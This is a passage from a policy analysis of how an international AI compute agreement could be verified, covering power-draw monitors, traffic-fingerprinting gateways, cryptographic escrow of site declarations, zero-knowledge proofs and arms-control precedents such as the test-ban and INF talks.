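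| Analog sensors | Inspectors re-run samples and compare the declared work with measurements such as power | Some error is tolerable | Tests for false records, models of expected power use, suitable sensors and tamper-proof enclosures |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | Enough people know, and one of them is willing to talk | Protected channels and regular private meetings with inspectors |
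| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for contradictions | People who collude cannot all lie convincingly | Agreed limits on the questions |
| National intelligence | Agencies use their own sources | The secret leaks somewhere | Little, but other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Security features inside the chip would show most clearly what the chip is doing, but their record is poor. According to Baker and colleagues, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in one group of Intel and AMD security technologies in 2024. Owners cannot repair a hardware flaw, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Inspectors could instead attach taps and sensors to existing chips, although the most complete taps would require manufacturers to redesign the networking hardware.

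The three layers that depend on people could start soonest. Large projects involve many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors for GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. But a government could give a secret project to a small, closely watched team, and the number of people needed will fall as AI takes over more of the work.

The layers seem slightly less independent than the phrase "largely independent" suggests. Re-running supports both the taps and the sensors, so a method of faking records could weaken two layers at once. A small, loyal team could also defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. But an owner who tampers with chips or sensors needs accomplices, any of whom might reveal it.

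### Recording what enters and leaves

An owner who secretly trains a model will usually want to get it out of the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., June 2026) proposes a gateway that would make this difficult. Every cable between the cluster and the outside world would run through the gateway, which would compute fingerprints of the traffic in both directions and send only those to inspectors. The operator would store the traffic itself. Inspectors could later pick fingerprints at random, and the operator would have to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which would re-run the work. If the operator had misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 of these random checks would have a 96% chance of revealing it.

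Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Passive splitters in the optical fibre give each side its own copy of the signal, so the operator can confirm that only fingerprints reach the inspectors, and the inspectors can confirm that nobody altered them. The gateway also removes small variations in the format and timing of the traffic that could carry a hidden message.

The design relies on others to guard the building against hidden cables and radio links, re-run the work, and judge whether it was allowed. The gateway does not record traffic between chips inside the data centre, so it would not directly reveal a secret training run. But if the owner used the resulting model on the same chips in place of a declared one, re-runs would probably expose the substitution.

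The largest remaining gap is information hidden in a model's ordinary answers. Because re-runs are not exact, inspectors have to tolerate small differences, which leave room for about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token. A data centre with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits per second. At that speed, the one-terabyte file of a trillion-parameter model would leak in less than three days. Making answers exactly reproducible would close most of the gap. DeepSeek released software for this in April 2026, and it apparently causes little loss of speed.

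Nobody has built the gateway yet. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits per second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits per second. Other engineers have built hardware that cleans traffic at that speed, so the gap may be mostly an engineering problem. Cankaya's group expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as paying a small team for a few months.

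### How much work a power meter can miss

A power meter is much simpler than the gateway, and inspectors could attach one without relying on the owner's chips or software. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, October 2026) calculates how much undeclared work an owner could run while the energy total still looked plausible.

The difficulty is that the energy used per operation varies. On an Nvidia A100, the predecessor of the H100, an operation took between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the number format. Even 16-bit operations ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mainly because some numbers take more energy to multiply than others. The chip also draws a varying amount of power for overhead, such as idling.

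Inspectors have to accept any total that honest work could have produced. If the declared work in fact took less energy than the inspectors must allow for, the difference could have paid for something else. The most hidden work that this energy could support is:

(declared work × uncertainty in its energy per operation + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

Hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free, so the smaller of these two limits bounds how much work a chip can hide. More declared work provides more cover but leaves less free time, so a chip can hide the most when it is partly busy with declared work.

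For the A100, the worst case occurs when declared 16-bit work takes up 42% of the chip's peak capacity of 312 trillion operations per second. The uncertainty about that work's energy use is then about 143 watts, and uncertainty about overhead adds 41, for a total of 184. At 0.51 picojoules per hidden 8-bit operation, 184 watts could power about 360 trillion operations per second, or 1.16 times the chip's declared capacity. The remaining 58% of the chip's time allows about the same rate, because the chip can run 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. That speed difference is also why hidden work can exceed 100% of the declared capacity.

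Inspectors who know more can lower the bound. Each row of the table keeps the conditions above it and adds one.

| Added condition | Most hidden work, as a multiple of declared capacity |
|---|---|
| Inspectors know the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| They re-run the declared work at the same clock speed and learn its energy cost almost exactly | 0.34 |
| The hidden work resembles the language-model calculations that the researchers measured | 0.071 |
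| The chip is active throughout, which narrows the range of overhead | 0.059 |

Inspectors cannot yet lower the bound to 0.34, because they would need to know the chip's clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues know of no method for this that is ready for use. Without the clock speed, re-running the work leaves the bound at about 1. The last two rows depend on assumptions about what the owner is hiding, which is what inspectors are trying to find out.

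The worst case may be too pessimistic, since it assumes that every condition favours the cheater at once. In a test on a real chip, the researchers hid work equal to 0.41 times the chip's declared capacity while matching the energy use of an honest run. The most work that could be hidden when checks combine a meter with a known number format therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16 times declared capacity.

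Even the strictest figure, 0.059, could let a lot of computation go undetected on a big cluster. Nobody has shown that it applies to 100,000 H100s, but if it did, the meter could miss nearly 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, which is more than many proposed limits on a single training run.

### Recognising training by its pattern

Energy totals leave out moment-to-moment changes in power, which carry a lot of information. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, a successor to the H100. They recorded 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work in five-second stretches. A trained classifier could tell training, serving and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not encountered. Training was easiest to recognise when the chip updated the model's weights.

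The classifier was less reliable when the researchers disguised training in a way it had not learned to recognise. It caught at least 99% of the recordings for three types of disguise, but only 48 to 88% for a fourth, until the researchers added a special rule. An inspector cannot prepare examples of every disguise a government might invent.

In November 2026, Kimpson tested a method that needs no examples of cheating (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*). Inspectors record the chip's supply current while it does permitted work, then look for later readings that differ. Kimpson collected 23.4 hours of current recordings from one H200 running a small language model (168 million parameters). The permitted activities were reading users' prompts, generating answers and idling.

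The monitor judged the current in five-second windows, starting a new one every second. It raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows looked unfamiliar. On the test day, Kimpson hid 192 episodes of training, lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes, among the chip's work for users. The recording cut four episodes short, and the monitor detected all of the other 188. The median delay was 3.0 seconds, not counting 47 episodes that began while an alarm was already on.

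There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and generated answers for less than half an hour, so the false-alarm rate for a busy chip is very uncertain, and the data are compatible with as many as six an hour. Even at one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a cluster of 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour. Inspectors might respond only when many chips raised an alarm together, but no one has tested such a rule.

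The method also depends on good reference recordings. Kimpson used one set to teach the monitor what permitted work looks like and another to set the alarm threshold. When both sets left out idle time, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. This would make the monitor useless, but inspectors would at least notice the problem. When only the first set left out idle time, the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms.

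An owner could cause the same silent failure by running some training while inspectors made the recordings. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings, spread them over several days and regularly run known training to check that the monitor still detects it. A monitor that detects obvious training in these checks may still miss well-disguised training.

### Two answers to different questions

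The power meter could miss more than a chip's entire declared capacity, while the current probe caught every hidden episode, because the two experiments measured different things. The October study used total energy to put an upper limit on the amount of hidden work. The November study used unfamiliar patterns in the current to detect hidden work, and deliberately ignored the current's overall strength. Its monitor could therefore show that something undeclared had run, but not how many operations it involved.

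An alarm from Kimpson's monitor does not establish that the work was training. Undeclared non-AI work kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time, and training that discarded all its results also set it off. Inspectors would have to treat an alarm as a reason to ask questions.

The wording of a declaration therefore affects how easily inspectors can check it. A pattern monitor is well suited to checking "These chips only served users this month", because any training would contradict it. "These chips trained one model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP" is harder to check, because inspectors would have to work out how much training took place and which model it produced, rather than just whether there was any. An agreement could make inspections easier by requiring companies to keep chips for training apart from chips for serving users, though inspectors would still have to monitor the serving chips continuously.

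### From one chip to a data centre

The measurements come from single chips, while the cluster in the example has 100,000. Kimpson's model was about 6,000 times smaller than a trillion-parameter model. A real operator serves many models under changing demand, and inspectors would need reference recordings of all that work. Nobody knows how quickly the cost of making them would grow.

Another October study, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), looked at using one power meter for a whole facility. In a large training run, all the chips calculate, then draw less power while they exchange results, and this cycle usually repeats about once a second. In simulations, a meter that took two readings a second could detect at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute windows, with false alarms in 1% of windows without training.

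The researchers also simulated eight ways of hiding the rhythm, and only one seriously weakened detection. At its strongest, this disguise hid training in up to 73% of windows, but the detection method still caught 87% of such runs within a day. In a small training experiment, the disguise required 93% more computing to reach the same result. If the same were true of large models, hiding a run this way would nearly double its cost.

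These results are encouraging, but they come from a mathematical model of a data centre. Operators keep measurements of whole facilities secret, and a single chip is a poor substitute because it has no other chips to exchange results with. On one A100, the rhythm changed the power draw by only about 0.4%. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure a group of chips with an external meter but do not yet have the equipment. Permitted work with a regular cycle could also cause false alarms, and batteries that protect the grid from sudden swings could smooth away the signal even when the operator is honest.

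*Article VII* of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* allows inspectors to use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and re-run declared work. If these methods cannot provide enough assurance about how chips are being used, the chips must be switched off. With today's tools, this requirement could apply to almost any large cluster.

The same article offers the milder option of limiting the speed of connections between chips. Groups of about 16 H100s could keep the fast links they need to run a large model, while slow links between groups would make it harder for them to train one together. Inspectors can check cables and switches more easily than calculations. But developers are getting better at training across scattered clusters, so inspectors would have to tighten the limit over time.

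## Sealing a full declaration and opening it in parts

Counting chips and re-running stored work both start from a detailed declaration. A government may refuse to give a rival such a declaration at the outset, partly because the rival could use a list of sites to choose targets. American negotiators had this problem with North Korea, and *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposed a way around it. North Korea would list all its nuclear and missile sites at the start, possibly before talks began, but hand over only a short code that fixed the contents of the list. It would then reveal the entries gradually, and the other side could use the code to check whether any had been altered.

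In 2005, a committee of the US National Academies suggested something similar for nuclear stockpiles. Glaser and Philippe developed the idea for warheads in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (2017), because most states were reluctant to declare their stockpiles at all. In an AI agreement, a state's opening total and its later site list could both come from one document, which the state would have to finish before it knew what anyone would check.

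### Making the seal

A state with 400 data centres would proceed as follows:

1. It writes an entry for each site, with the location and the chips.
2. It adds a long random number to each entry.
3. It computes a hash of each entry, the same kind of short code that can serve as a fingerprint of a model's weights.
4. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until a single value remains.
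5. It gives this top value to the other side and keeps everything else.

The result is a hash tree, also known as a Merkle tree. For just four sites, whose entries have the hashes A, B, C and D, the calculation is:

top value = hash(hash(A, B), hash(C, D))

To open site 4, the state reveals the entry and its random number, along with C and hash(A, B). Inspectors compute D, combine it with C, combine the result with hash(A, B), and check that they get the top value they already hold. If the state had changed a single digit of the entry, the values would not match. The inspectors learn nothing about the other three sites. A tree for 400 sites has nine levels, so opening one entry means revealing nine such hashes, or 288 bytes if each is 256 bits long.

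An entry can also have sealed parts of its own. In the North Korean scheme, the outer level gives the type of site, its coordinates and its status, plus a hash of an inner level that lists warheads, missiles, uranium and plutonium. The state can open the outer level and keep the inner one sealed until just before a visit. An AI entry could have three levels, which would fit the order in which negotiators are likely to want the information:

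| Level | Contents | When the state might open it |
|---|---|---|
| Outer | Coordinates, owner, type of building | When the two sides exchange site lists |
| Middle | Types of chip, numbers, identifiers | Before an inspection |
| Inner | Training runs, with dates and compute | Once inspectors can check how chips are used |

At handover, the recipient can't tell whether a sealed file contains a real declaration or meaningless data, so they should insist on opening a few entries immediately.

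### Why each entry needs a random number

Opening site 4 gives the other side C, the hash for site 3. Suppose its intelligence officers already know where site 3 is and that it uses H100s, and lack only the number of chips. Without the random number, they could compute the hash for every count from 0 to 200,000 and see which one produces C, which would take an ordinary computer about a second. The random number prevents this because they would also have to guess a value with 2²⁵⁶ possibilities. Some digital identity documents use the same protection, according to *A Security Analysis of Verifiable Credential Verification Pipelines* (2026). The holder can reveal one item, and the random values keep anyone from working out the rest.

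Each entry needs its own random number. If the state used one number for the whole list, opening the first entry would reveal that number, and others could then use it to test guesses about the entries still sealed.

Philippe and colleagues also put a random number from the other side into each entry. The state cannot have computed the hashes before it received that number, so it cannot pass off an old seal as a new one.

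### Opening entries at random

If a state kept its list secret without sealing it, it could wait to hear which sites inspectors had chosen and then write accurate entries for those sites. A seal prevents this because the state cannot correct false entries later.

Suppose 8 of the 400 entries are false, and inspectors open 40 at random and visit the sites. They miss all the false entries only if all 40 come from the 392 true ones:

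chance of finding at least one false entry = 1 − (ways to choose 40 from 392) ÷ (ways to choose 40 from 400) ≈ 57%

A quick approximation gives nearly the same answer. Inspectors have a 90% chance of missing each false entry, so the chance that they miss all eight is about 0.9⁸, or 43%, which leaves a 57% chance of finding at least one. If they opened another 40 entries in each of the next two years, that chance would rise to 94%. These figures assume that a visit always exposes a false entry. If it did so only four times in five, the first-year chance would fall from 57% to about 49%.

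The formula counts every site equally, however many chips it holds. A state that misreported only one very large site would therefore face just a 10% chance that inspectors opened that entry in the first year. Inspectors should also be allowed to choose a few extra sites themselves, such as those that seem to use too much power.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper by Naci Cankaya of MIRI, proposes sealing and sampling records of individual computing tasks. It uses a rule from cryptography that cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection times the penalty for getting caught exceeds the expected gain. By this rule, a 57% chance of detection is enough if the penalty is more than about 1.75 times what the state hopes to gain. Such a penalty seems achievable when the state expects a modest advantage, but perhaps not when it expects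 a decisive lead in AI.

Cankaya also warns that a party that cheated could blame a mismatch on a technical fault, while a rival that treated every fault as cheating would soon wreck the agreement. The parties would need to agree beforehand on what counts as a false entry, since a small discrepancy, such as ten missing chips out of 20,000, is probably a clerical error.

Philippe and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea might prefer to choose the order in which sites are opened, starting with those that outsiders already know about. This would make it easier for North Korea to agree, but the 57% figure would no longer apply, because a cheating state could open all 392 true entries before inspectors saw a false one.

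The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, suggests using public random number generators to choose which parts of a declaration to open. In its example, a state without a treaty partner seals a declaration of its missile silos, and the random numbers determine which empty silos it must show to satellites. A government could use the same method for data centres, though it would have to let someone inside to count the chips.

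### Testing for omissions

Opening all 400 entries would not reveal a site the state had left out. To detect omissions, the other side must find a suspicious site by its own means and then ask whether it was on the sealed list.

With a simple list, the state would have to open every entry to prove that a site was not on it. Philippe and colleagues therefore lay a grid over the map and give each point a fixed place in the tree. Their grid for North Korea has 151,200 points, spaced one minute of latitude and longitude apart (about 1.8 by 1.4 kilometres). They expect only 100 to 200 sites, so nearly all the entries are sealed statements that nothing is there. A similar grid over China would have about 8 million points, which a computer could still hash within a minute or so.

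Suppose American analysts see a building with unusually large cooling equipment and send China its coordinates. China opens the entry for that point. If the entry lists a data centre, China declared it from the start, and inspectors can check the details on a later visit. If the entry is empty, China must allow a special inspection to show that the building contains nothing China should have declared. A state that expects such questions has good reason to seal a complete list, but the state could refuse the inspection, as North Korea did in 1993.

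The grid is impractical for choosing sites at random, because with 400 sites among 8 million points, inspectors would hit one about once in 20,000 draws. The state could solve this by also sealing a numbered list of the 400 sites, though this would reveal how many there are. It could then cheat by putting a secret site on the grid but leaving it off the list. Inspectors would never draw that site, and it would pass the test for omissions. Each site's entry on the grid should therefore include its number, so that inspectors can check it against the list.

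How well the test works depends on the intelligence behind it. If a state omitted ten sites and outsiders had an independent 10% chance of spotting each, they would have a 65% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the sites were small and well hidden, with a 1% chance each, that would fall to under 10%. Asking about random points would hardly help. The parties would probably want a yearly limit on questions anyway, because a rival with unlimited questions could gradually map every site, and each question also reveals what the rival has been watching.

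### Keeping the seal up to date

Philippe and colleagues assume a freeze, in which North Korea stops producing weapons material and agrees not to move items between sites. But AI companies install new chips all the time, so a declaration sealed in January would be out of date by December.

The remedy is to make a new seal at fixed intervals. The state signs each seal together with a hash of the previous signed seal, so it cannot later deny or replace an earlier one. MIRI's draft treaty would have states update their chip registers at least every 90 days, which would mean four or five seals a year.

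However, each update gives a dishonest state a chance to correct a false entry before inspectors reach it. Inspectors who count the chips at a site today cannot verify how many were there in March. They should therefore open several successive entries for the same site and compare the changes with sellers' delivery records. If an entry rises from 5,000 chips to 20,000 in a quarter with no deliveries, the state will have to explain where the additional 15,000 came from.

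*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes a system that can handle much more frequent updates, several a day. Each warhead has a "passport", a chain of sealed records that grows whenever someone moves, inspects or dismantles the warhead. With each update, the state proves mathematically that the change follows the treaty's rules. For instance, without revealing the warhead's location, it can prove that the warhead has not gone to a forbidden place. The US State Department saw a prototype in 2023.

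The records would come from the databases that the American and Russian militaries already use to manage their warheads. Perry and Zhukov expect these to be accurate, because a government that kept false records could lose track of its own weapons. Cloud companies also need to know where their chips are, but losing a server is much less serious than losing a warhead. Even if the first record in a chain is false, every later change can still follow the rules.

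### How long a seal stays secure

A hash function can fail in two ways. Someone may find a way to work backwards from a hash to the entry, which would expose the secrets, or may find two different entries with the same hash, known as a collision. A state that could produce collisions before it made the seal could prepare two versions of an entry and decide later which one to open. With a sound 256-bit function, finding a collision by brute force takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts and working backwards takes about 2²⁵⁶, both far more than any computer could make.

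A hash function that was once secure can later be broken. Researchers produced a collision for SHA-1, once a widely used function, after expecting one for many years. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) reports that each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. It names no algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the hash functions in a seal would be affected.

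If doubts arise about a hash function, the state can seal the same declaration again with a better one. This protects against later changes to the entries, but it would not restore secrecy, since the other side would still have the old hashes.

Two rivals may also distrust each other's hash standards. Perry and Zhukov combine an American hash function with a Russian one, and an agreement with China could use the Chinese standard, SM3. Writing the two hashes side by side prevents alterations as long as either function is sound, but it exposes the entry if either one leaks. Philippe and colleagues recommend a more elaborate combination that prevents both alteration and exposure as long as one function is sound.

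### Proving a claim without opening the entry

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. With such a proof, a state could show that its 400 sealed chip counts add up to 1,320,000 without opening any of them. This would tie the national total to the site list from the first day, so inspectors who later found a false site entry would know the total was false too.

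Physicists have adapted the idea to warheads. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Nuclear Science* describes a test that sends neutrons through a warhead and a reference warhead to confirm that they match without revealing the design. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) proposes a simpler safeguard. The instrument never records a full spectrum and gives inspectors only the few counts they need to accept or reject the object. Inspectors must still be confident that the reference warhead is genuine. A proof about a sealed list has the same weakness, because it can show that the numbers add up but not that the chips exist.

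*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that when a claim depends on an outside judgement or measurement, zero-knowledge checking is impossible in general, but becomes possible if the outside source signs its answers. An inspector or a tamper-proof sensor could count the chips at each site and sign the result, and the state could then prove that the signed counts matched its sealed entries. The rival government would see only the proof, but the inspector or sensor would have the counts, and both sides would have to trust that person or device.

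Claims about training are harder to prove because the proof has to cover so many calculations. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove every step of a training run and combine the proofs into one certificate. Fine-tuning is the natural place to start because it changes only a small part of the model. Other systems prove a narrower claim, for example that a sealed checkpoint reaches a stated score on inputs an auditor chooses. The computation needed for this proof doesn't depend on how long the training took, so the proof reveals little about how much compute the developer used.

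Cryptographic proofs are getting faster for models already in use. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents methods that take milliseconds instead of minutes, but they do not cover training. Cankaya keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback until they mature. In the meantime, the secure facility would check sampled records and release only an answer in an agreed form.

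Companies have already tried something similar. In August 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) reported that it had tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without either side seeing the other's secrets, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The encrypted weights and test questions went into a protected area of Google's hardware after both sides had approved the code that would run there. This is an advance for domestic audits, but the Chinese government would hardly trust a protected area on Google's hardware.

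*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes putting an AI auditor inside such protected hardware to answer questions about private files, for example whether a program does what its owner claims. Ordinary cryptographic proofs handle such questions badly. Someone who asked enough questions could reconstruct the files, so the system limits the number of questions and the information in the answers.

Answers that are harmless individually can reveal a secret when combined. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, points out in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that regular summary reports could reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments. He cites recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but cautions that this does not show how well a whole inspection system would hold up against a hostile state. The timing of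 seals can also leak information. If a state made a new seal whenever chips arrived, its rival would learn the delivery dates without opening an entry, which is a good reason to make seals on a fixed schedule.

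## What disclosure reveals, and how much certainty is enough

Even a carefully sealed declaration has to reveal something to a rival, and any information that reassures the rival may also help it. For example, inspectors who confirm that a data centre holds 20,000 chips also learn which building the rival would have to bomb to destroy those chips.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem is the main reason states seldom limit their weapons. Arming is expensive, so two rivals would usually do better to agree on the outcome an arms race would produce and save the money. The common explanation for why they don't, that each fears the other will cheat, leaves open why a state would refuse to remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere.

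According to Coe and Vaynman, monitoring must make detection likely enough to deter cheating, without revealing so much that the inspectors' government would gain more by attacking or arming than by keeping the agreement. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the inspected state can safely allow, no deal is possible.

Leaving out a small discount for delay, their condition for deterring a cheat is:

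(p + d × (1 − p)) × R ≥ p × G − c

Here p is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that the rival detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. R is the reward for compliance, which the cheat loses once the rival knows. G is the gain from success, and c is the cost of trying. If p is 10%, R is 20, G is 60 and c is 1, d must be at least 17% to deter cheating. If G is 120 instead, d must be at least 50%. A state that could safely accept monitoring with up to a 40% chance of detection could therefore make a deal when G is 60 but not when G is 120.

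Monitoring does not have to be perfect, but it has to be better when cheating would bring a bigger advantage. If governments believe a short lead in AI would be decisive, they will need to monitor each other much more closely than if they expect AI to spread quickly.

Iraq shows how badly the two requirements can conflict. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, at a time when the United States was trying to have him overthrown. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he had weapons to hide, which contributed to the 2003 war.

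Negotiators of the INF Treaty eased the conflict between verification and secrecy. American officials first asked for inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they could not accept such inspections of their own factories. They later proposed access to a single Soviet missile plant, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

Coe and Vaynman also examine the years between the world wars and several other Cold War negotiations. The rivalries they cover account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure shows how much was at stake, but not how often fear of exposure prevented a deal.

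### Where chips, training runs and models fall

How much an inspection reveals depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) compares 24 weapons technologies on two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The more widely it is used, the more an inspector might see beyond the technology itself.

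The same nuclear plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and only close inspection can show which. But the plants are isolated enough that inspectors learn little about the rest of a country's forces. Warships are easier to identify and more closely tied to the rest of a country's forces. Spies could recognise a battleship under construction, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 did without inspectors.

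The difficulty of verifying limits on a technology can change over time. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, unlike the space rockets, and limits became possible without inspections.

Arms control has the worst prospects when a technology is widely used and its military uses look like its civilian ones, a combination Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". Anti-satellite weapons fall into this category, and talks on them failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and American officials feared that inspections would expose much of what they did in space.

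Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone, which seems right for an agreement that bans military AI but permits civilian AI. But a limit on training compute would apply regardless of purpose, so inspectors would only have to tell large training runs from other work. Their comparison also excludes components such as microprocessors. The table applies their two variables to an agreement that limits chips, runs or models directly.

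| Object of the limit | Can inspectors tell what is forbidden? | What else might they see? | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Usually, if the limit concerns number and place | Little from a count; much more if they study how customers and armed forces use the chips | Combat aircraft, which inspectors counted under restricted access |
| Large training runs | Partly, because of their size and duration | A company's methods and plans | Chemical plants, whose owners feared for their trade secrets |
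| Models | Hardly, since one model can repair software or attack it | Products, unpublished research and military uses | Anti-satellite weapons |

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest rules on behaviour instead of possession. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on one such rule, that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. But a government can respond only after someone has broken the rule, which may be too late if the violation is a cyberattack on a power grid.

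### What a rival learns

A national total shows how much computing a state could mobilise. One million H100-equivalents, running at 40% of peak, could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about a month if the government diverted them all to one task. Regular totals also show how fast the stock is growing. Washington would probably learn more from an exact Chinese total than Beijing would from an American one, because outside estimates of China's stock are so uncertain.

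A rival could use a list of site locations to choose targets for attack or sabotage. This risk is greatest if the list includes military sites in ordinary-looking buildings or shows which sites depend on one another.

Schedules of training runs show the pace of research. Suppose a company gives notice of a large run in March, reports in April that the run has stopped, and gives notice of another run of the same size in June. Its rivals can guess that something went wrong and that the next model will be about three months late.

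Records of the work itself are the most damaging of the four disclosures because they reveal a company's methods. A rival can use a good training method for years, while a total is out of date within months.

Daley points out that a rival can learn more from even a narrow report by comparing it with power use, satellite images, hiring and publications. Patterns of chip outages might show how reliable a country's computing is. The rival can also store the data and analyse it again later with better AI, so a government has to consider what its reports might reveal several years from now.

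### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley bases his argument on a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a threshold, and a jointly governed secretariat would compare the declarations with records of chip use. He worries that the problems of such a system would make one another worse.

Suppose inspectors ask for hourly records from every chip, and a laboratory that fears what these would reveal offers monthly averages instead. 100,000 H100s can perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days, and a monthly average could easily hide a run that short. Opponents of the agreement say this proves it can't be verified, and they demand access to the code as well as the hourly records, which gives the laboratory more to fear than before.

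Better analysis would let inspectors learn more from the monthly averages, but it would also let them work out more of the laboratory's secrets. Daley therefore argues that a technically stronger monitor can leave less room for agreement. This will happen only if the improvement exposes more secrets than it spares the laboratory from disclosing. The INF sensor had the opposite effect, because it replaced a close look at each missile with an answer to a single question.

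### Three inspections or seven

A famous dispute over how much doubt to accept concerned underground nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish a test from an earthquake, so the United States and Britain wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites in the Soviet Union.

Kennedy wrote in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that the United States had at first insisted on 12 to 20 inspections a year and then suggested 8 to 10. Khrushchev would accept two or three. He believed an American negotiator had mentioned two to four, but the negotiator denied it. Khrushchev also feared that the inspectors would spy on their way to the sites, and Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable precaution against this.

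By April 1963 the two sides were three inspections a year against seven. In a joint letter in the records of the Department of State (1963), Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Khrushchev that this difference "should not be impossible to resolve". But Khrushchev wanted to fix the number and leave the procedures for later, while the Western leaders wanted to settle most of the procedures first. One idea was a quota covering several years, and a newspaper report from that month, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, put the Western offer at about 30 inspections over seven years, or just over four a year. The treaty that the three governments signed later in 1963 did not cover underground tests.

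Scientific evidence probably couldn't have settled the choice between three and seven inspections. Suppose the instruments left 100 unexplained tremors a year, and ten of them were secret tests. Three random inspections would have a 27% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 53% chance. Inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but neither number would guarantee that they found a test. Whether 27% was enough depended on how much a few secret tests would matter and what would happen to a government caught carrying them out.

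Gallagher, in *The Politics of Verification*, traces such controversies through the test-ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton. In Daley's summary, technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable positions, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate. They can also exploit the uncertainty. For example, a state could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed that a cheat would succeed at this, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be. *The politics of verification* (1993), an article with the same title as Gallagher's book, accuses opponents of misrepresenting the uncertainties in American monitoring and then calling them a fatal flaw.

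Coe and Vaynman see domestic politics as less fundamental. In their view, hawks can block agreements only because each side refuses the intrusive monitoring that would satisfy the other side's hawks. This explains Khrushchev's refusal to go above three inspections better than it explains Washington's refusal to go below seven. Better instruments may have justified part of Washington's drop from 20, but no measurement established seven rather than six as the minimum.

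Governments would likewise have to decide how much hidden AI computing they can accept. The experiments with power meters help estimate how much computing a chip could hide, but they cannot determine how much is acceptable. Two governments might, for example, ask for a 90% chance of detecting an undeclared run of 10²⁶ FLOP within 60 days. They should agree on such a standard before they test the equipment, because it is easy to raise it after seeing the results.

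### Is the loop unavoidable?

Daley's loop is not inevitable, because demands for access can fall instead of continuing to rise. In the test-ban talks the Western demand fell by about two-thirds, though not far enough for an agreement. In the INF talks it did fall far enough, and the Soviet position also changed, because the political leaders concluded that their generals were resisting inspections largely to cover up waste and incompetence. Leaders in both countries could therefore stop the loop, at least when they wanted the agreement and had a tool that protected their main secrets.

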